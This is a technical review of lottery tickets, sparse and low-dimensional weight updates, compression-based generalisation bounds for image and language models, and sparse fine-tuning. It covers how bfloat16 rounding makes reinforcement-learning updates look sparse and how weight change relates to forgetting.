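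| Network | Mask from the rule, untrained weights | Trained mask, untrained weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 79.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 22.3% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 23.7% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 24.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Apart from the scaling, the weights that a trained mask keeps stay at their initial values. The network learns only through the choice of which weights to remove. The distance the remaining weights moved is therefore a poor guide to how much a sparse network has learned from its data.

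Finding a mask that makes an untrained network classify images does not mean the network already contained a working classifier. A mask changes what each unit computes by cutting off some of its inputs. With all their inputs, the same units may not recognise anything, so gradient descent would have no particular tendency to strengthen them. Suppose every pair of units had many connections, with weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, both positive and negative. A mask could then produce almost any network of that shape, even though nothing useful was present beforehand.

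In a more precise version of the lottery idea for the lazy regime, a ticket is any function that the linear approximation around w0 can produce with a small change in the weights. The random initialisation determines which tickets exist, and training selects one that fits the data. Selecting a ticket generally changes all the weights slightly, so this version gives a reason to expect short updates but not sparse ones. It also applies only while the linear approximation holds, and in experiments by Chizat and colleagues, normally trained networks did much better than their lazy counterparts.

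### How far ticket weights move

Frankle and Carbin measured how much each of Lenet's weights changed while they trained the full network, to test whether a winning ticket succeeds because its initial weights happen to be close to good final values. The weights that later formed the winning ticket tended to change more than the others. The selection method may exaggerate this difference, since keeping the largest final weights favours those that grew, but the result still gives no support to that explanation.

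Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, compared lottery tickets with networks that had the same mask but random initial weights. They measured how far each was from the pruned solution, the trained and pruned network that supplied the mask.

| Distance to the pruned solution | Ticket before training | Ticket after training | Random weights before training | Random weights after training |
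|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 13.6 | 8.0 | 17.5 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 147 | 39 | 200 | 216 |

The ResNet-50 tickets, which started from rewound weights, must have moved at least 108 on average, since their distance to the pruned solution fell from 147 to 39. Tickets therefore start closer to a good solution than random weights do, but still move a long way during training. This is compatible with Frankle and Carbin's measurement, which compared the ticket's weights with the other weights in the same network.

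The tickets also ended up in the same region as the pruned solution, and the loss did not rise along the straight line between them. It did rise between the pruned solution and networks trained from random weights. On ImageNet, tickets and the pruned solution gave different predictions for 9.4% of images, compared with 20.3% for networks trained from random weights and 16.2% for pruned solutions from other initialisations. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets largely relearn the pruned solution. If so, their good generalisation comes from the earlier training of the full network, which the experiment was meant to help explain.

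Distance between weights may also be the wrong measure of how close a ticket is to its solution. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied small networks that learn logical clauses, where they could identify the code the network uses for each feature. Winning tickets corresponded to places in feature space that were already close to the final codes before training. Selecting tickets by distance and movement in feature space often worked better than established weight-based methods.

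For networks that process graphs, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) found in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Gambling* that the sparse network's ability to tell different graphs apart is also crucial. They proved that under certain conditions the sparse network can do this as well as the full network.

### Penalising the distance that tickets move

*Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2022) gives more direct evidence that distance plays a role. Sakamoto and Sato suspected that high learning rates prevent winning tickets by moving the weights too far from w0, so they added a penalty on the squared distance that the remaining weights moved. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at the usual learning rate, the right penalty sharply reduced the accuracy lost through pruning, and winning tickets appeared. A penalty on the norm of the weights, measured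 from zero, did not have this effect. The distance penalty also helped VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and both networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Sakamoto and Sato changed the distance deliberately, so their result is stronger evidence than a correlation. But they judged success by how closely the sparse network's test accuracy matched the full network's, so part of the benefit could come from easier training, as it did with rewinding. The penalty also does not include the distance that the removed weights moved when pruning set them to zero.

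They also found that tickets obtained at low learning rates lay in sharper minima than subnetworks trained at high rates. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, produced flatter tickets. It raised the accuracy of VGG-16 with 10% of its weights from 91.8% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10, so tickets don't need sharp minima. At the high learning rate on ResNet-20, however, this method did not produce winning tickets, whereas the distance penalty did, so the failure there was not due to a lack of flatness.

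A PAC-Bayes bound with ordinary Gaussian noise around w0 is unsuitable for pruned networks. Every removed weight has moved from its initial value to zero, so the bound can get worse as the network gets sparser. Sakamoto and Sato use a prior that sets each weight to zero with probability 1 − q, and otherwise draws it from a normal distribution around its initial value. If the posterior keeps a fixed set of k weights and both distributions use the same noise σ, the divergence is

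r_k²/2σ² + k ln(1/q) + (p − k) ln(1/(1 − q))

where r_k is the distance moved by the remaining weights only. The other two terms are the cost of specifying the mask, which the prior cannot know in advance. For a network of ResNet-20's size, with 274,000 weights, keeping 10% costs about 89,000 nats. With 50,000 examples, the square-root bound from the previous section then limits the gap to only 0.94, even if the remaining weights do not move.

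Sakamoto and Sato used their version to compare sparse ResNet-20 networks trained at different learning rates. Its divergence and training error together distinguished winning tickets from failed ones, while a Gaussian prior centred on zero did not. The comparison changed both the centre of the prior and the treatment of removed weights, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from measuring distance from w0. They also excluded rewinding, which larger networks need.

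### The information in the mask

The simplest argument that lottery tickets explain generalisation, that a network with few weights can compute few functions, works only for a mask fixed in advance. The procedure chooses the mask after training on the data, so we have to count the functions available under every mask it could have chosen.

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) account for this in *No Free Prune* with an effective parameter count. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is the number of remaining weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the training data, which measures how much the data determine the mask. The mutual information is zero if the mask is chosen without looking at the data, but it can be as high as about 286,000 bits for a mask that keeps 50,000 of a million weights. A ticket's effective parameter count can therefore be much higher than its number of remaining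 weights.

Their theorem concerns how smoothly a network can fit noisy labels. If the network's training error is below the noise level by a fixed amount, then, with high probability, its output must change at some point by at least about

√(nD/p_eff)

per unit change in the input, where D is the number of input dimensions and p_eff the effective parameter count. A higher count therefore permits a smoother fit but does not guarantee one. Kumar, Luo and Sellke suggest that this is why winning tickets exist but methods that prune before training usually fail to find them: masks chosen before training carry little information about the data.

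Calculating the mutual information directly was feasible only in a tiny network, so the experiments on larger networks tested how many noisy examples a pruned network could memorise. These networks had two hidden layers and were trained on random points with random labels, and on corrupted pictures of clothing. With the same number of remaining weights, networks from iterative magnitude pruning memorised more than those pruned before training, which fits the theory. The experiments do not measure how much information a large network's mask carries, which could be far below the maximum.

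## Counting the bits in a sparse or low-dimensional change

A pruning mask adds to a lottery ticket's effective parameter count because the data influence which weights survive. The most direct argument that sparse updates generalise comes from similarly counting the bits needed to describe the update. If a short message is enough to rebuild the trained network from w0, that network is one of relatively few that training could have produced with a message that short, however many weights they have.

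### The bit-counting bound

Suppose we fix the initial weights w0, and a code for writing down weight changes, before seeing any data. Messages of L bits can describe at most 2^L changes, and therefore at most 2^L networks. This is the earlier case of a finite set, with K = 2^L. If we give each network an equal share δ/2^L of the permitted failure probability, a step called a union bound, and limit only how far the test error exceeds the training error, then with probability at least 1 − δ

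generalisation gap ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The formula assumes we know L in advance. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* proves a version without this assumption, in which each network gets its own share of the permitted failure probability. If no message in the code is the beginning of another, a network with an L-bit message can have the share δ/2^L, because such shares add up to at most δ. The formula then holds for every network with that network's own L, though the guarantee is weaker for networks with longer messages.

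This guarantee does not justify inferring that a particular network will perform well on new data because it is simple, an inference that Sterkenburg and colleagues warn against. The guarantee holds because any code has few short messages, and a different code would assign them to different networks.

For a network with 1,000,000 weights, 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the limits are:

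| Weights that change, at 8 bits each | Bits for positions | Bits for values | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, in positions fixed in advance | 0 | 8,000 | 0.22 |
| 1,000, in any positions | 11,400 | 8,000 | 0.33 |
| 10,000, in any positions | 80,800 | 80,000 | 0.96 |
| All | 0 | 8,000,000 | 6.8 |

There are about 2^11,400 ways to choose 1,000 weights out of a million, so recording which weights changed takes about 11,400 bits, which is more than recording the values of the changes. The bound on generalisation error is useful only if the change is very sparse. With this many examples, it is nearly vacuous once 1% of the weights change.

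The 999,000 unchanged weights add no bits to the message, but only because anyone with the random seed can regenerate w0. Trying 1,000 seeds and keeping the best would add 10 bits. If w0 were unknown, the message would have to contain all million weights, however few had changed.

The formula does not include the distance r, so the argument applies to sparse changes of any length. It gives no reason to expect training to produce sparse changes.

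The bound also gives no useful guarantee for a network that fits random labels, as it should. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues prove that almost no random labelling has a description much shorter than the list of labels itself. Anyone who has the images can recover the labels from a network that fits them all, so the network almost always can't be encoded in far fewer bits than the list. For CIFAR-10, the list takes about 166,000 bits, which is enough to make the bound vacuous.

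### Training in a random subspace

A change can have a short description even if it alters every weight. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks whose weights had the form

w = w0 + Pz

where P is a fixed random matrix with p rows and d columns, and z is a list of d adjustable numbers that start at zero. Gradient descent changes only z, so the weights can move in only d directions. Li and colleagues then increased d until the network performed well, and called that value the intrinsic dimension.

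"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" explains the idea with a problem that has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the weights in each group must add up to a given number. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional space of solutions. A random ten-dimensional subspace through any starting point will almost certainly meet that space.

For a network with two hidden layers and 199,210 weights, d = 750 was enough to reach 90% of ordinary training's accuracy on MNIST. A small convolutional network with 44,426 weights needed about 290. Li and colleagues also measured the intrinsic dimension of 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths. It varied by a factor of only 1.33, while the number of weights varied by a factor of 24. In these networks, extra weights mostly added more ways to solve the problem and did not make it harder.

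When Li and colleagues required the full accuracy of ordinary training instead of 90% of it, the measured dimension varied widely and was sometimes almost as high as p. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the measured value depends on the optimiser as well as the permitted loss, so it is not a property of the task and network alone.

At 32 bits per number, 750 numbers take 24,000 bits, which limits the gap to about 0.37 with 60,000 examples. We don't need to encode any positions, because the seed for P is fixed along with the seed for w0.

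Restricting training to a random subspace tends to increase how far the weights must move. In a linear model fitting one example, projecting the most effective direction onto the subspace keeps only about √(d/p) of its length, so the weights have to move about √(p/d) times as far for the same effect. With p = 199,210 and d = 750, that is a factor of 16. A change with a short description can therefore have a large r.

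### Bounds for image classifiers

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, apply the bit-counting argument to pruned networks. Their message lists the positions of the non-zero weights and, for each one, an entry in a short table of permitted values. They then subtract some bits because the network tolerates Gaussian noise in its weights, which means the message specifies the weights more precisely than necessary. They count the change from zero rather than from w0, so the count does not use the initialisation.

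On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues kept 1.5% of the weights of a convolutional network and obtained an error bound of 46%. On ImageNet, they compressed MobileNet, a small network, to an effective 350 kilobytes and obtained a bound of 96.5%. The pruned network's measured error was about 40%, and guessing would give 99.9%. The square-root formula would have been vacuous here, because it adds about 90 percentage points to a training error of 35%, which puts the bound above 100%. They used a PAC-Bayes formula by Olivier Catoni that is tighter when the message is long relative to the data.

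In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues obtained much lower bounds by training in a random subspace through w0. They also restricted each number in z to a few values learned during training, and used shorter codes for the more common values. To isolate the effect of the subspace, they repeated the procedure with pruning instead of the subspace. The table gives error bounds in per cent, with message lengths in kilobytes in brackets.

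| Dataset | Guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Random subspace | Pruning, otherwise the same method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 46 | 11.6 (0.4) | 47.9 (6.5) |
| FashionMNIST, pictures of clothing | 90 | 91.6 | 32.8 (0.8) | 54.9 (3.5) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 (1.2) | 100 (57.8) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 (4.1) | 99.9 (50.7) |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | about 94 (46) | Not reported |

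Pruning did worse, even though *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* found that pruned and retrained networks often reached a low loss with fewer adjustable numbers than random subspaces needed. That count leaves out the bits needed to specify which weights remain.

In the CIFAR-10 result, compression shortens the message but raises the training error. The message contains 3,500 numbers with seven permitted values each, or about 9,800 bits. The square-root formula then limits the gap to about 0.26. The remaining 0.32 or so of the bound must be the compressed network's error on its training images, which ordinary networks fit perfectly.

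The bounds change as they should when the data changes. With shuffled labels, they were 100% for every subspace dimension. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels instead, convolutional networks lost their advantage over fully connected ones in both the message length and the bound.

However, the bounds do not explain why wider networks generalise better. As the CIFAR-10 network got wider, its message grew slowly and the bound eventually worsened. The best bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than there were training images.

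### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. Hoeffding's inequality requires the loss to have an upper limit, but this loss has none. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) limits the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing, so that no token gets a probability near zero.

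They trained versions of GPT-2 from random weights. In the matrices they allowed to change, the change was the product of two thin matrices, and a random subspace determined the entries of those. All other weights stayed at w0. These are the results for the version with 124 million weights, in bits per token:

| Model | Bound | Measured loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional change from w0 | 12.12 | 10.53 |
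| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The bound allows the compressed model's top prediction to be wrong up to 96.41% of the time. Versions with up to 849 million weights had slightly lower loss bounds, between 11.95 and 12.10, so a larger network did not weaken the guarantee in this case.

These bounds treat each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on each other. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token as an example instead. It compares each token's actual loss with the expected loss given the preceding text. These differences average out even when the tokens are dependent, so a version of Hoeffding's inequality still applies.

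This increased the number of examples to 1.2 trillion, enough to give useful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B with no compression except rounding the weights. At 2 bits each, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits, so the square root in the formula is about 0.2, which the bound multiplies by the range of the loss. The guarantee is narrower than the one for documents because it covers new continuations of passages in the training data but not new passages.

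Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, got a tighter bound from this approach by using the fact that the loss varies less from token to token in better models. They tested it on Pythia models that had been trained on about 20 tokens per weight at that point in training. In a typical case, with 3 bits per weight, they calculate that the loss on new tokens exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8 nats per token. For comparison, the training loss is about 2 nats per token, and random guessing gives about 11. The observed gap is usually tiny, because these models see most of their training text only once.

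Both of these token-level bounds count the bits in every weight instead of measuring a change from w0. They work because there are so many tokens, not because the change is small or sparse.

Finzi and colleagues also estimate how much information training adds to the initial network. They imagine a sender and a receiver with identical untrained copies. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, using the current network's predictions to shorten the message, and both copies then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the text using the trained network, is an estimate of the information in the network.

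For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, while the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of weights, so the information per token fell as the models got larger. At the sizes tested, the estimate was higher than a simple count of 4 bits per weight, and on this trend it would fall below that count only at around 20 billion weights. The estimate measures the change from w0 in bits, regardless of how many weights moved or how far, but Finzi and colleagues point out that it does not explain why the amount of information is low.

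### The compressed network and the original

The main objection to these bounds is that they apply to a compressed network and so may not explain why the original generalises. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues that a bound which accepts a large training error in exchange for a short message may measure the quality of the compression scheme rather than what makes the original network generalise. It also found that the complexity term in the 2022 bounds of Lotfi and colleagues hardly changed as the training set grew, although a good measure should reflect how more data changes the learning problem.

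Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the Lotfi and Finzi papers, replies to this objection in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that networks trained in a subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that whether a network can be compressed is evidence about how well it generalises. He adds that the recent bounds for models with billions of weights do not require restricting the weights to a low-dimensional space.

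The claim about performance does not hold for the GPT-2 experiment, where the compressed model's loss was more than twice the original's and its text was often ungrammatical. The claim is more convincing for the rounded models. In the typical case that Finzi and colleagues describe, rounding adds only about 0.1 nats to the loss, so the bound applies to a model very close to the original. But that bound does not support an explanation based on w0.

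The link between compression and generalisation has better support. Zhou and colleagues prove that a training method that overfits on average must produce networks that need long descriptions. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels. Pruning half the weights barely affected training accuracy in any of them, but with heavier pruning, accuracy fell faster in the networks that had learned more random labels. A short description guarantees a small generalisation gap but isn't necessary for it, so failing to find a short description proves little about the original network.

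Wilson also cites a CIFAR-10 error bound of 16.6% as evidence that these bounds can be tight. But that figure is in effect a test on held-out images, because the centre was trained on 80% of the data and the best subspace dimension was then zero.

More broadly, he disputes that networks generalise because training keeps them near their initialisation. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with a low training loss, and these networks generalised about as well as ones trained by SGD. In his view, among weights that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more of the weight space than those that generalise badly. If this is also true of large networks, where random search is impractical, they could generalise well even if training took them far from w0.

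## Fine-tuning pretrained models with small or sparse changes

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights. In fine-tuning, w0 holds the weights of a network already trained on another task, usually with much more data, and r is the distance that further training moves them. The earlier bounds still apply as long as the pretrained weights do not depend on the new training examples. Staying close to w0 can improve predictions on new examples of the new task, which is generalisation in the sense used so far. It can also preserve abilities the network already had, which is retention.

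### Penalties and limits around the pretrained weights

Ordinary weight decay pulls a pretrained network's weights towards zero, and so away from the values learned in pretraining. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, replaced it with the penalty (α/2)‖w − w0‖², which they call L2-SP. It resembles the distance penalty used with random initialisation, except that w0 is the pretrained weights. The new final layer has no pretrained values, so it keeps ordinary weight decay.

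They fine-tuned residual networks on three image datasets. To measure how well the networks retained their old task, they put the original final layer back and tested them on that task, which was scene recognition for the networks fine-tuned on MIT Indoors and ImageNet for the others.

| New task | Training images per class | New-task accuracy, weight decay | New-task accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on old task, weight decay | Points lost on old task, L2-SP |
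|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors | 80 | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs | 100 | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech 256 | 30 | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256 | 60 | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP improved both generalisation and retention. On Caltech, the gain on the new task was larger with fewer training images, as expected if the penalty limits overfitting. A variant that penalised changes more heavily in weights important to the old task reduced the losses on that task to between 3.2 and 4.9 points but did not improve accuracy on the new task, so better retention does not always bring better generalisation.

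Li and colleagues also tried a penalty on the absolute size of each change, which favours leaving individual weights exactly at their pretrained values. It did worse than L2-SP, and in one setting worse than weight decay. They attribute this to the optimiser, which doesn't handle the abrupt change in the penalty's slope at w0 well, so the result is only weak evidence about sparse changes in general.

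Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, set a hard limit instead. After each training step, they check how far each layer has moved from its pretrained weights, and shrink the change if it exceeds the limit. They measured distance either by the Frobenius norm or by the maximum absolute row sum (MARS). The MARS distance adds up the absolute changes in each unit's incoming weights and takes the largest total in the layer. For a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, the accuracies on seven new tasks were:

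| New task | No penalty | L2-SP | Frobenius limit | MARS limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 51.8% | 60.2% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Butterflies | 70.0% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| Flowers | 76.7% | 83.1% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Pets | 84.2% | 86.2% | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| Faces | 75.4% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Textures | 66.2% | 69.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Caltech | 75.3% | 79.9% | 78.5% | 79.1% |

All three methods in the table beat unrestricted fine-tuning on every task. A penalty on the MARS distance was less reliable than the hard limit, and on butterflies and flowers it did slightly worse than no penalty. Gouk and colleagues also varied the limits on the pets task. Very tight limits caused underfitting and very loose ones caused overfitting, although overfitting reduced accuracy only slightly. They attribute the small size of this drop to early stopping.

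Part of the gain may have causes other than staying close to the pretrained weights, w0. Label smoothing, which trains a network to make slightly less confident predictions, does not use w0. With ResNet-101, it ranked above L2-SP on average and beat both hard limits on Caltech. With a smaller network, EfficientNetB0, it did worse than L2-SP on most tasks, including by 13 points on aircraft.

The hard limits were motivated by a bound for feed-forward networks. Its main term is proportional to

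(1/√n) · (2N₁ · 2N₂ … 2N_L) · Σ (Dⱼ/Nⱼ)

where Dⱼ limits the MARS distance that layer j moves, Nⱼ limits the layer's MARS norm before and after training, and L is the number of layers. Halving all the distances halves this term. The number of weights does not appear, but the norms can still depend on width. For a random layer with weights of typical size 1/√h, the MARS norm is roughly 0.8√h. Depth is a bigger problem: in a plain network of 101 layers with all norms equal to 1, the factors of 2 alone multiply to about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Gouk and colleagues found their bounds too loose to guarantee anything useful even for a small MNIST network. The accuracy results are therefore better evidence for limiting distance than the theorem is.

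### Changing only a few weights on purpose

Fine-tuning can also work when most weights stay exactly at w0. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, Guo, Rush and Kim (2020) wrote the fine-tuned weights as w0 + δ and penalised the number of non-zero entries in δ. Since gradient descent cannot optimise a count directly, they gave each entry an adjustable probability of being non-zero and trained these probabilities together with the sizes of the changes. They then kept the largest 0.5% of the changes and trained those further.

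They tested the method on BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights, using GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks:

| Method | Share of weights trained or changed per task | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.6 |
| Diff pruning, with weights also grouped by matrix | 0.5% | 80.6 |
| Diff pruning | 0.5% | 79.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, then keep and retrain the largest changes | 0.5% | 75.5 |
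| Train only the last layers | 3.8% | 68.2 |

The choice of weights mattered more than their number. Training a well-chosen 0.5% of the weights matched full fine-tuning, while training the last layers changed more weights and did much worse. No sparse method beat full fine-tuning, though, so the experiment does not show that sparsity improves generalisation. The change is also not sparse enough for the earlier bit-counting bound to be useful, because recording the positions of the changed weights alone takes about 15 million bits. The bound is therefore vacuous with fewer than about five million examples.

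Lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning, introduced in *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2021), is simpler. It fine-tunes the whole model, selects the weights that changed most, resets every weight to its pretrained value, and then trains only the selected ones. The update is sparse because the other weights stay at their pretrained values, w0, whereas an ordinary lottery ticket sets them to zero. Zhou and colleagues found that freezing unused weights at random initial values made tickets worse, but pretrained values are more useful because they already form a working network.

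Separate sparse changes can also be added together. *DeFTX* (2025) describes combining a change learned for a language with another learned for a task to produce a model for that task in that language. On languages with little training data, this beat the leading method based on adapters, which are small modules inserted between a model's layers. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) extends sparse fine-tuning to LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights by repeatedly replacing some of the weights selected for training with others. This often did better than LoRA, which restricts the change in each matrix to a product of two thin matrices.

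Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, offer a theoretical reason why sparse changes might generalise. Their argument uses stability, meaning how much the loss on a training example changes when one removes that example and trains again. If training is stable, the model cannot depend much on any single example, which limits overfitting. For a share s of weights that may change, they prove that the average change in loss is at most

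2ρ² / ((Λ + 2(1 − s)) n)

where ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, and Λ is the smallest curvature of the training loss at the solution. The proof assumes that removing one example moves the solution only slightly. Making s smaller lowers the limit, but when Λ is near zero, going from 50% of the weights to 0.5% only about halves it.

The theorem is closer to a result about distance than one about sparsity. Fu and colleagues replace the rule that certain weights must not change with a penalty on their squared changes, then average over random choices of those weights. The average penalty is (1 − s)r², which is L2-SP with a particular strength. Diff pruning uses the training data to choose which weights to change, so the assumption of a random choice does not describe it well. Fu and colleagues also note that a model with too few adjustable weights may be unable to fit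 the data, so they expect test error to fall and then rise as s gets smaller.

### Sparse changes under reinforcement learning

Some fine-tuning appears to produce sparse changes without any rule or penalty that enforces sparsity. One example is reinforcement learning, in which a language model typically generates its own answers and learns to make the ones with higher rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. Across 10 language models and 7 algorithms, which the paper classifies broadly as reinforcement learning, only about 5% to 30% of weights changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, changed 85% to 94% of weights.

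The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices, and the average rank of the changes was over 99% of the maximum in the four models tested. A sparse matrix can have full rank. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.9% zeros, but no product of thinner matrices equals it. Sparse changes therefore need not have the low rank that LoRA assumes.

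Mukherjee and colleagues then went back to w0 and trained only the weights that had changed in the full run, using the same data and settings. They tested two methods: DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and PRIME, which rewards intermediate steps as well as final answers. With DPO, the average score on reasoning tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3 for the full run. With PRIME, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%. Over 90% of the weights matched those of the full run to within 0.00001. As with lottery tickets, however, the choice of which weights to train came from a completed run on the same data, so the experiment does not show that they could have been chosen in advance.

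They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers that the model already finds likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs made almost no difference. The share of unchanged weights was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

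### How rounding hides small updates

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding when computers store the weights. Language models commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, so the spacing between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Near 0.02 the spacing is about 0.00012, so a step of 0.000001 leaves a stored weight of 0.02 unchanged.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its values before and after fine-tuning were exactly equal. By this test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted any change up to 0.00001 as no change, which can miss real changes because bfloat16 values near 0.0005 are only about 0.000004 apart. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so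 that more updates exceeded the rounding threshold, the sparsity largely disappeared.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient in a single training step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. A step has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its bfloat16 value. The common optimiser Adam usually moves each weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in their experiments, so a single step of that size changes the stored value only of weights smaller than about 0.0008. They also note that reinforcement learning usually needs lower learning rates than supervised fine-tuning to remain stable, which may partly explain the contrast between the two. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports much sparser changes with plain SGD,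 which, unlike Adam, does not enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients.

Rounding at each step cannot explain every unchanged weight, because training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up. At this learning rate, about 20 steps in the same direction would visibly change a weight of 0.02. A weight that looks unchanged after thousands of steps must therefore have received much smaller updates, or updates that mostly cancelled out. This accumulation helps explain why the share of unchanged weights falls during training, as both Mukherjee and colleagues and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) report.

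Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained model concentrates updates on particular weights, and that rounding makes the changes look sparse. They compared five models that different groups had trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one type of matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. When they rotated some layers in a way that preserved the network's outputs, the overlap in those layers fell to the level expected by chance.

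This evidence does not fully separate the two explanations. In every run, the values a weight can take are closer together when the weight is small, so rounding alone would make some of the same weights change repeatedly. Rotating a layer also changes which of its weights are small. A more direct test trained different groups of weights while freezing the rest. Training mainly small weights and those outside the matrix's dominant directions followed the full run closely, while training only the weights most important to those directions gave the worst results.

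The clearest evidence about whether sparsity matters comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). When they repeated their training with 32-bit weights, the sparsity disappeared but performance was identical, so good performance did not depend on leaving most weights exactly unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues' subnetwork experiment suggests that the tiny updates hidden by lower precision also contribute little to performance.

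The rounded model is still a sparse update of w0, but specifying which 20% of its 7 billion weights changed would take about 5 billion bits.

### Weight change as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues were mainly interested in how well models keep their old abilities after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning.

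To find out what determines forgetting, they built a smaller experiment. They trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions could solve the task. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve could explain from each measure:

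| Measure of change | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence of the outputs | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence of the outputs | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in hidden units, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the same measure used in the PAC-Bayes bounds, but here it compares outputs on the new task instead of weights. The forward version, which averages over the original model's outputs, predicted forgetting much better than any measure of weight change. The comparison does not include the unweighted distance r, but the results for the three related measures give little reason to expect r to do as well. In the language models, the same type of curve explained 71% of the variation.

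Weight distance can fail to predict forgetting because it ignores direction. Suppose an old task depends only on w1 + w2. A change of (10, −10) has a length of about 14 and doesn't affect the task, while a change of (0.5, 0.5) has a length of only 0.7 but raises the output by 1. Limiting distance, as L2-SP does, can still reduce forgetting because it restricts changes in every direction. It can also rule out large changes that would have done no harm.

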